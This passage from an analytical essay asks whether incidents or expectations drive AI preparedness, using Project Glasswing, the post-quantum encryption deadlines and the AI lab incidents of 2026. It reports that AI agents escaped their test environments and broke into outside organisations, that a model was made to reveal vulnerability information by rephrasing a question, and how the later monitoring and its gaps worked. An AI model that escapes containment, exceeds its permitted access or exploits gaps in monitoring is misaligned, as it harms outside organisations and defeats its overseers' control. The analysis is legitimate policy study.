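The usual objection to all these funds is moral hazard. AI Frontiers proposes to counter this by charging developers with worse safety practices a higher coupon, based on an independent index. At the proposed size, both the moral hazard and the effect of the higher coupon would be small. If a developer's share of the fund were $100 million, improving its safety enough to cut the coupon from 14% to 10% would save it $4 million a year, which would hardly influence a company as rich as Anthropic. A much larger fund would give developers a stronger reason to be careful, but also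 more reason to rely on the fund if the index measured safety poorly.

### Project Glasswing

AI developers can also give defenders time to repair weaknesses before attackers have the tools to exploit them. In April 2026 Anthropic had a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model, and that other developers would soon build similar ones. Anthropic therefore withheld Mythos Preview from the public and gave it first to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software.

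Anthropic also promised up to $100 million in free use of the model. It later expanded the project to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance.

The partners found more than ten thousand serious flaws in the first month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as an older Claude model had helped it find in an earlier version. These repairs count as early because Mozilla made them before the public could use a model of this kind to look for the flaws.

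Progress was much slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports a count by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck. In Anthropic's public ledger of November 2, Garrity found 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. Only about 4% of the reported flaws were marked as fixed.

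A dashboard published by Anthropic (2026) gives a higher figure for the same date, with 629 of 5,087 reported flaws patched, or about 12%. The two sources have almost the same total for reported flaws but differ on how many of them maintainers have fixed. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a flaw as patched if a fix has appeared since the company sent its report, but doesn't explain why the ledger lists so many fewer patched flaws.

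Even on the more favourable count, the backlog of unpatched flaws roughly tripled between May and November, from 1,499 to 4,458. In May, maintainers had patched 97 of the 1,596 flaws reported. Over the next 23 weeks, Anthropic reported about 150 flaws a week and maintainers patched about 23. At that pace, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic reported no new flaws.

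Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of fixes in May. Maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and many reports were recent. Some maintainers fixed flaws without announcing it. Others were overloaded, and a few asked Anthropic to slow down. The 90-day period can't explain why the oldest reports remained unfixed in November. Overload probably matters most. Companies using another Claude model patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, largely because they were repairing their own code and didn't have to wait for volunteers. This fits the prediction that preparation works best where the organisation paying for it would also bear the loss.

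Some reports also wasted maintainers' time. Outside security firms confirmed 94.2% of the flaws they checked, but Anthropic sent 3,225 reports directly to maintainers without that check. The maintainers of cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, received 45 reports. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), they had published 34 of these, of which they had rejected 19, rated six as low severity and not yet assessed nine.

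VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, has criticised Glasswing from the start. Its count is still useful, but it doesn't measure everything the project achieved. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the ledger leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products. VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic. The flaws may never have been very dangerous, or defenders may have fixed the dangerous ones in time, which would be another case of the preparedness paradox.

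Glasswing shows that a developer can give up some sales to let defenders go first. But the head start loses its value once attackers have similar models, and users stay exposed until known flaws are fixed. Paying more people to write and install repairs would now probably do more good than finding another thousand flaws. Anthropic supports a programme that helps maintainers sort through reports. It also plans to shorten the disclosure period for serious flaws to 30 days in January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). A shorter deadline could speed up repairs, but if a volunteer misses it, attackers will learn about the flaw sooner.

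### Replacing encryption before anyone can break it

Banks, hospitals and governments protect much of their data with encryption that a large quantum computer could break. Post-quantum cryptography is encryption designed to withstand such a computer. Nobody knows when someone will build one, but in an interview with AIwire (2024), an official at NIST, the American standards agency, mentioned estimates of 10 to 15 years and warned that preparations had to start that far ahead.

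Waiting is risky because attackers can copy encrypted data now and read it later. The cryptographer Michele Mosca's rule of thumb is to add the years the data must stay secret to the years the switch will take. If the total exceeds the time until a quantum computer arrives, some data will be exposed. Suppose a hospital must keep records secret for 15 years and needs five years to replace its encryption. If the computer arrives in 12 years, the last records the hospital protects with the old method will be readable eight years too early.

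The American government has set dates for switching to quantum-resistant encryption even though it doesn't know when the harm will occur. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that an executive order moved the federal deadline from 2035 to 2030. From January 1, 2027, new equipment for national security systems must use quantum-resistant methods. *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that NIST will deprecate the two main older families of encryption, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, after 2030.

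These binding steps come before the expected harm, though officials began them because of quantum computers rather than AI. They are also late by the standard of the 2024 interview. The R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026) notes that the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, told organisations in December 2026 to speed up immediately, but that the first step on its list was to find out what encryption they were using. An organisation that still has to make that inventory has four years to finish a job that NIST wanted people to start 10 to 15 years ahead.

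AI has since added to the urgency. On November 30, Anthropic published mathematical results found by an AI model, including a new quantum attack on the kind of mathematics behind two of NIST's post-quantum standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. A panel of cryptographers judged the attack hopelessly impractical in its current form but expects it to improve. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that even 2^1000 operations on a quantum computer would be far too few for the attack to break the smallest versions of the standards.

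On December 3, NIST (2026) announced that it had assessed Anthropic's results and "remains confident" in its post-quantum standards. It urged organisations to "aggressively accelerate" the switch to those standards, starting with their most critical systems. It also wanted cryptographers to revisit their projections, because AI was giving them increasingly capable analysis tools.

These events raise the objection that a reserve may protect against the wrong threat. Organisations are spending years on a defence against quantum computers, and an AI model could one day find a weakness in that defence. CIRG still recommends switching to the new standards, because a quantum computer could break the older systems with far less effort than the new attack requires. To limit the damage if the new standards fail, it also recommends combining schemes based on different mathematics, making each scheme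 easy to replace, and developing more alternatives.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that someone breaks an older scheme over the next decade and a 5% chance that someone breaks a newer one. If a company uses both together, an attacker has to break both, which has a 1% chance of happening if the two breaks are independent. They may not be, since an AI model good enough to break one scheme could also help break the other. Being able to replace a scheme quickly helps whether or not they are independent, much as planning by capability prepares a government for several kinds of crisis. It protects data the company sends after the replacement, but not data an attacker has already copied.

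## What the incidents of 2026 show about preparation

Governments set dates for replacing encryption years before anyone was likely to break it. People who think such foresight is rare offer an alternative to the expectation account. They argue that institutions may see a danger coming, and even agree on a remedy, but pay for it only after a visible disaster.

If expectations of harm drive preparation, most new measures should come before serious incidents, but if disasters drive it, most should come after. In 2026 AI agents left their test environments and broke into other organisations' computer systems, so both predictions can be compared with what companies and governments did.

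### Warning shots and policy windows

A limited but visible incident counts as a warning shot only if it leads people to act against a larger danger, and many incidents change nothing.

The political scientist John Kingdon offered an explanation in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), after 247 interviews with people who worked on American health and transport policy. He described three "streams" that run mostly independently of one another:

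- The problem stream contains the conditions that officials regard as problems, often because of a crisis or an alarming statistic.
- The policy stream contains the proposals that specialists have worked out, sometimes many years earlier.
- The politics stream contains elections, the public mood and pressure from organised groups.

Major change becomes likely when problems, policies and politics come together, which Kingdon called a policy window. Windows usually close quickly, so advocates who already have a proposal do better than those who start writing one after the crisis.

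American drug regulation is an example. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating drug companies since 1959, but by mid-1962 his opponents had gutted his bill. Then newspapers reported that the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad, and that a single government reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had kept it off the American market. The United States had largely avoided the harm, but the news was enough to get a stronger version of the bill through Congress within three months. Although thalidomide's problem was safety, the law's best-known requirement was that companies prove their drugs work, because Congress used the proposal that was ready.

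In Kingdon's model, an incident can decide when a government acts while earlier preparation decides what it does.

### Voters reward relief

Elected politicians have another reason to wait for a disaster. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared how American counties voted in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with what the federal government had spent in each county on disaster relief and preparedness during the three years before each election. Relief included payments to farmers for lost crops, and preparedness included flood control and training for firefighters.

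Their method compares each county with itself in other elections and removes nationwide swings, so neither a loyal county nor a landslide year distorts the result. It also accounts for how the county voted in the previous election, because presidents sent more relief to places that already supported them.

Raising a county's relief from $1 to $10 per person gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there, or roughly one vote for every $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes, even when a project began and ended within one presidential term. Voters rewarded only relief paid directly to individuals, not other relief such as grants to local governments for clearing debris. They may have been responding more to the money than to how well the government handled disasters.

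Healy and Malhotra compared disaster damage with preparedness spending in the previous two presidential terms. They estimated that 1% more spending, or $6.7 million, cut damage in the next term by 0.105%, or $49.4 million. Each dollar therefore saved about $7.37 in that term, and about $15 in total after adding savings in later terms and allowing for interest and wear on flood defences.

The estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error that runs from about $3 to $27 saved per dollar spent on preparedness. It is also an average, so if officials had already chosen the best projects, the next dollar would save less. Even a saving of $3 would justify spending more, yet from 1985 to 2004 the government spent an average of $195 million a year on preparedness and $3.05 billion on relief.

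The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* disputes the idea that the public doesn't value preparation, and argues that legislators underestimate its appeal. The paper and the view it disputes could both be right. People may value a flood wall when they think about it, but rarely think about it on election day because they can't see the damage it prevented. Managers at an AI company face a similar difficulty, since customers notice a new model but not an escape the company prevented.

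### How the agents got out

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack and had deliberately reduced some of their safeguards. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them, compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI says nobody had told them to target Hugging Face.

Anthropic disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Meta's models also reached real organisations during evaluations, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. On September 16, OpenAI disclosed six more safety incidents, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). Later that month,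 one of OpenAI's research models gained limited access to the internet.

The break-ins were incidents rather than near misses because the agents entered outsiders' systems without permission. They were small compared with a cyberattack like NotPetya.

OpenAI had foreseen part of the danger. In December 2025 it announced that it was planning as though new models could pose a "high" risk (Coulton, *OpenAI*, 2025). It was strengthening its models for defensive work, training them to respond safely to harmful requests and setting up an advisory council of security specialists. Most of these steps are aimed at stopping people from misusing a model or protecting others from those people. But the July 2026 incident began in OpenAI's own tests, without a human attacker. OpenAI had tried to isolate the models, so someone there had evidently considered an escape, but the company had underestimated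 how easily one could happen.

### What was in place before July

Some responses to a breach, such as pausing training or opening an investigation, can only come afterward. The timing of standing measures is better evidence of preparation, because OpenAI and the European Union could have put all of them in place before July.

| Standing measure | Date | Status at the time of the July breach |
|---|---|---|
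| OpenAI's incident response plan | Described in May 2026 | Existed |
| OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents | Before July 2026 | Existed, with gaps |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | Existed |
| EU power to enforce those rules | August 2, 2026 | Planned but not in force |
| OpenAI's rule for pausing a suspicious run | August 18, 2026 | Came after |
| OpenAI's new internal process for reporting safety issues | September 16, 2026 | Came after |
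| OpenAI's guidelines for safety cases | September 28, 2026 | Came after |
| OpenAI's Control Room, for tracking and stopping AI jobs | November 9, 2026 | Came after |
| OpenAI's training without live internet access | Described on November 18, 2026 | Came after |

The response plan that Blockport described told staff how to assess and contain an incident. But OpenAI didn't monitor every run in which a model could use tools, so the staff responsible for carrying out the plan might not have learned of an incident. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest, including its largest reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards. But METR's October report on OpenAI's monitoring found that the company wasn't monitoring reinforcement learning runs when METR's testing began.

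Immediately after the breach, OpenAI stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It checked each piece of work before restarting it. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold on August 18.

Under the new monitoring, detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes and expects them to pause the run if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports the same rule. An agent that can copy files in seconds could therefore keep acting for about an hour after the system first detected something suspicious.

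OpenAI estimates that monitoring a model adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run it. A company that spends $1 billion a year on computing to run its models would spend another $200 million to monitor them. A manager who thought an escape was unlikely could easily have put off that expense.

The September escape led OpenAI to pause training and evaluation of its most capable models a second time, from September 20 to October 1. The August repairs had evidently left at least one way out. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reports that by November the company had cut its frontier training off from the live internet. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, the job now stops automatically. A person can also order a central system to halt a research model's output within 35 seconds. Gruetzemacher recommends installing this kind of automatic cut-off before an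 incident, but OpenAI adopted it only after two escapes.

The safety cases are less complete. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough to operate, and operators of aircraft and nuclear plants already use them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In September OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and was still writing a framework for them. By November it had introduced them, along with one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release.

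This sequence fits the rival account well, but OpenAI gave two reasons for what it did in August. One was the breach, and the other was early evidence that Astra, its next model, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI came to that view on August 7 and began monitoring all of Astra's tool use in response. The framework already required safeguards during the development of a "Critical" model, so OpenAI would have had to do something even if Hugging Face had never been attacked. The breach better explains the immediate halt, but this if-then commitment explains part of the rest of OpenAI's response.

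Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI is rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023, when many of the concerns it addresses were still theoretical.

### What the European Commission had ready

The European Union was better prepared than OpenAI in that it had already scheduled enforcement of its rules for general-purpose models. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the rules took effect on August 2, 2025, and that the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. That was 12 days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, but legislators had set the date long before the breach.

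The Commission began to use its powers on these cases in the autumn. Its AI Office decided that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered were insufficient and sent both companies formal questions. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, as saying that the questions concerned security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. Officials also wanted to know whether the agents had reached any organisation based in the EU.

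By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January, according to the Bloomberg report that Stanciuc summarises. A spokesperson publicly confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. A breach of the rules can cost a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the AI Act applies to the break-ins at all, since the agents escaped from a test environment and the Act exempts research. The Commission could argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research properly, but lawyers dispute that reading. Europe had a law, a regulator and a penalty ready, but the law may not cover testing, which is when these incidents happened. Britain made a similar mistake when it planned for a pandemic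 but assumed it would be influenza.

The White House also took steps in the autumn towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a move Amodei welcomes. These steps followed the summer's break-ins, but the timing alone doesn't show that the break-ins caused them.

### A restriction without a disaster

The American government had restricted two AI models before the July breach. On June 12, Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline because the Commerce Department had barred foreign nationals from using them. According to Lawfare, the models returned on July 1.

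A test result prompted the order. *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) cites media reports that researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable after its release, got it to reveal information about software vulnerabilities by rephrasing a question, and took their findings to the White House. Some reports suggest that they told Anthropic first.

Anthropic called the vulnerabilities minor and argued that rival models could find the same ones without any trick. Dozens of security executives signed a letter describing the capability as normal for a model that writes secure code. One of them, Chris Wysopal, pointed out that taking the models offline also hurt defenders, who use them to find flaws in their own software. He thought the usual remedy would have been to tell Anthropic and let it fix the problem.

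The case shows that governments can act before harm occurs, but it is poor evidence of preparedness because no published rule linked this kind of test result to this kind of order. Officials used export controls, which were designed for other purposes, and Wysopal complained that no part of the decision process was open.

Political conditions, which Kingdon calls the politics stream, may explain the government's response as much as the test does. The government had already blacklisted Anthropic in March, after a dispute over military use of Claude. Amazon also sells rival models, so its motives may have been mixed. Officials might have handled the same finding with a phone call if it had concerned a company on better terms with the government.

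### Anthropic's November delay

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it does what people intend, and to protect its weights from theft. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's statement, in which he wrote that Anthropic had acted "proactively" and that no incident, or credible suspicion of one, had prompted the delay. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

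Anthropic also adopted an experimental 14-day waiting period, during which it won't use a significantly more capable new model to help build its successors. Amodei wants a law that would initially set the period at 60 to 90 days.

These are the best examples from 2026 of a developer slowing down without an incident to force it. Together with Project Glasswing, they support the expectation account. Amodei's concern also predates the summer. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello.

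However, a company can act proactively and still be responding to earlier events. By November, Anthropic had disclosed its own break-ins and seen OpenAI stop work twice. In August, according to Axios, it had argued that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Three months later it decided that it needed a higher standard. Amodei's statement rules out a new incident as the direct cause of that decision, but the accumulated effect of several earlier ones may have influenced it. So may Anthropic's forecast, announced on November 10, that AI was about to speed up its research dramatically.

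Some people doubt that the delay was a real sacrifice. One reader of StanislavKrym's post suggested that Anthropic might just have finished training one set of models and moved its computers to the next stage of work, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, so investors apparently didn't expect the delay to be expensive, though other news may have moved the price.

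Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's researchers keep working in the meantime. He thinks his model slightly understates the effect. He also estimates that a 14-day waiting period that stayed in force as AI took over more of the research would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and a period of 60 to 90 days by about two months.

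These are middle values from a very uncertain model. Lifland favours a much longer international slowdown but still sees the 14-day waiting period as useful practice. By that reasoning, Anthropic will learn whether its staff can work for two weeks without their best tool, before a law or an emergency requires it.

### What caused what

A handful of cases can't settle whether incidents or expectations drive preparation. If a company announces a new safety measure about once a month, at random, there is a 63% chance that it will announce at least one in the month after any given incident, even if the incident had no influence.

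A company's stated reasons, and how closely its measures match the failure, are better evidence that an incident prompted those measures than dates are. OpenAI named the Hugging Face breach as a reason for its August measures, many of which addressed the failure directly by isolating models and monitoring what they did. But Anthropic, which had similar break-ins, didn't pause in August. If incidents alone determined companies' responses, the two should have acted more alike.

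Incidents also give people reason to change their expectations, so acting after one can be sensible. Suppose a safeguard costs $20 million a year and would prevent $100 million of losses if a model escaped. A company that puts the yearly chance of an escape at 10% should decline it, because the expected saving is only $10 million. If an escape at another developer then raises the estimate to 40%, the expected saving is $40 million and the company should buy it. A company that waited even though it had always put the chance at 40% would support the rival account. Outsiders can't tell which account fits OpenAI without knowing what its managers believed in June.

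The evidence also has a selection effect, because nobody hears about the escapes that earlier precautions prevented. OpenAI's isolation may have held in thousands of tests before it failed in July. The table lists the standing measures before and after one failure, so it can't show how often preparation worked.

In *Against Wake-Up Calls*, Leicht doubts that people should count on warning shots. He argues that near misses have little political effect because few make national headlines. The events of 2026 partly support this. Small break-ins were enough to make OpenAI change its procedures and a regulator ask questions under powers it already had, but both are much easier than passing a new law.

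Leicht also expects good safeguards to prevent the small incidents that might have served as warnings. If ordinary criminals can't get past a model's safeguards, the first to do serious damage may be a determined group with a stolen copy of the model, and the first visible incident could be very large.

A warning can also lead people to prepare for the wrong thing. Leicht's example is the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that the German army went around in 1940. Most of the measures OpenAI has added since July keep models inside their test environments. Those measures would do little to stop a customer from using a released model to develop a pathogen. They can still be worth taking, but a company that spent its whole safety budget on preventing a repeat of the last failure would be more exposed to a different one.

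Leicht's objection that people may not recognise a harm as AI-related is the hardest to test. An attack by a criminal using an AI model could look like the work of an unusually skilled gang, and investigators might need years to trace a pathogen's origin. The July break-ins became known as AI incidents because the agents belonged to developers who disclosed what had happened. Leicht therefore wants much more investment in identifying AI's role quickly, while politicians are still paying attention. If investigators take a year to discover that an AI model helped cause a blackout, the legislature may already have spent the money on firewalls.
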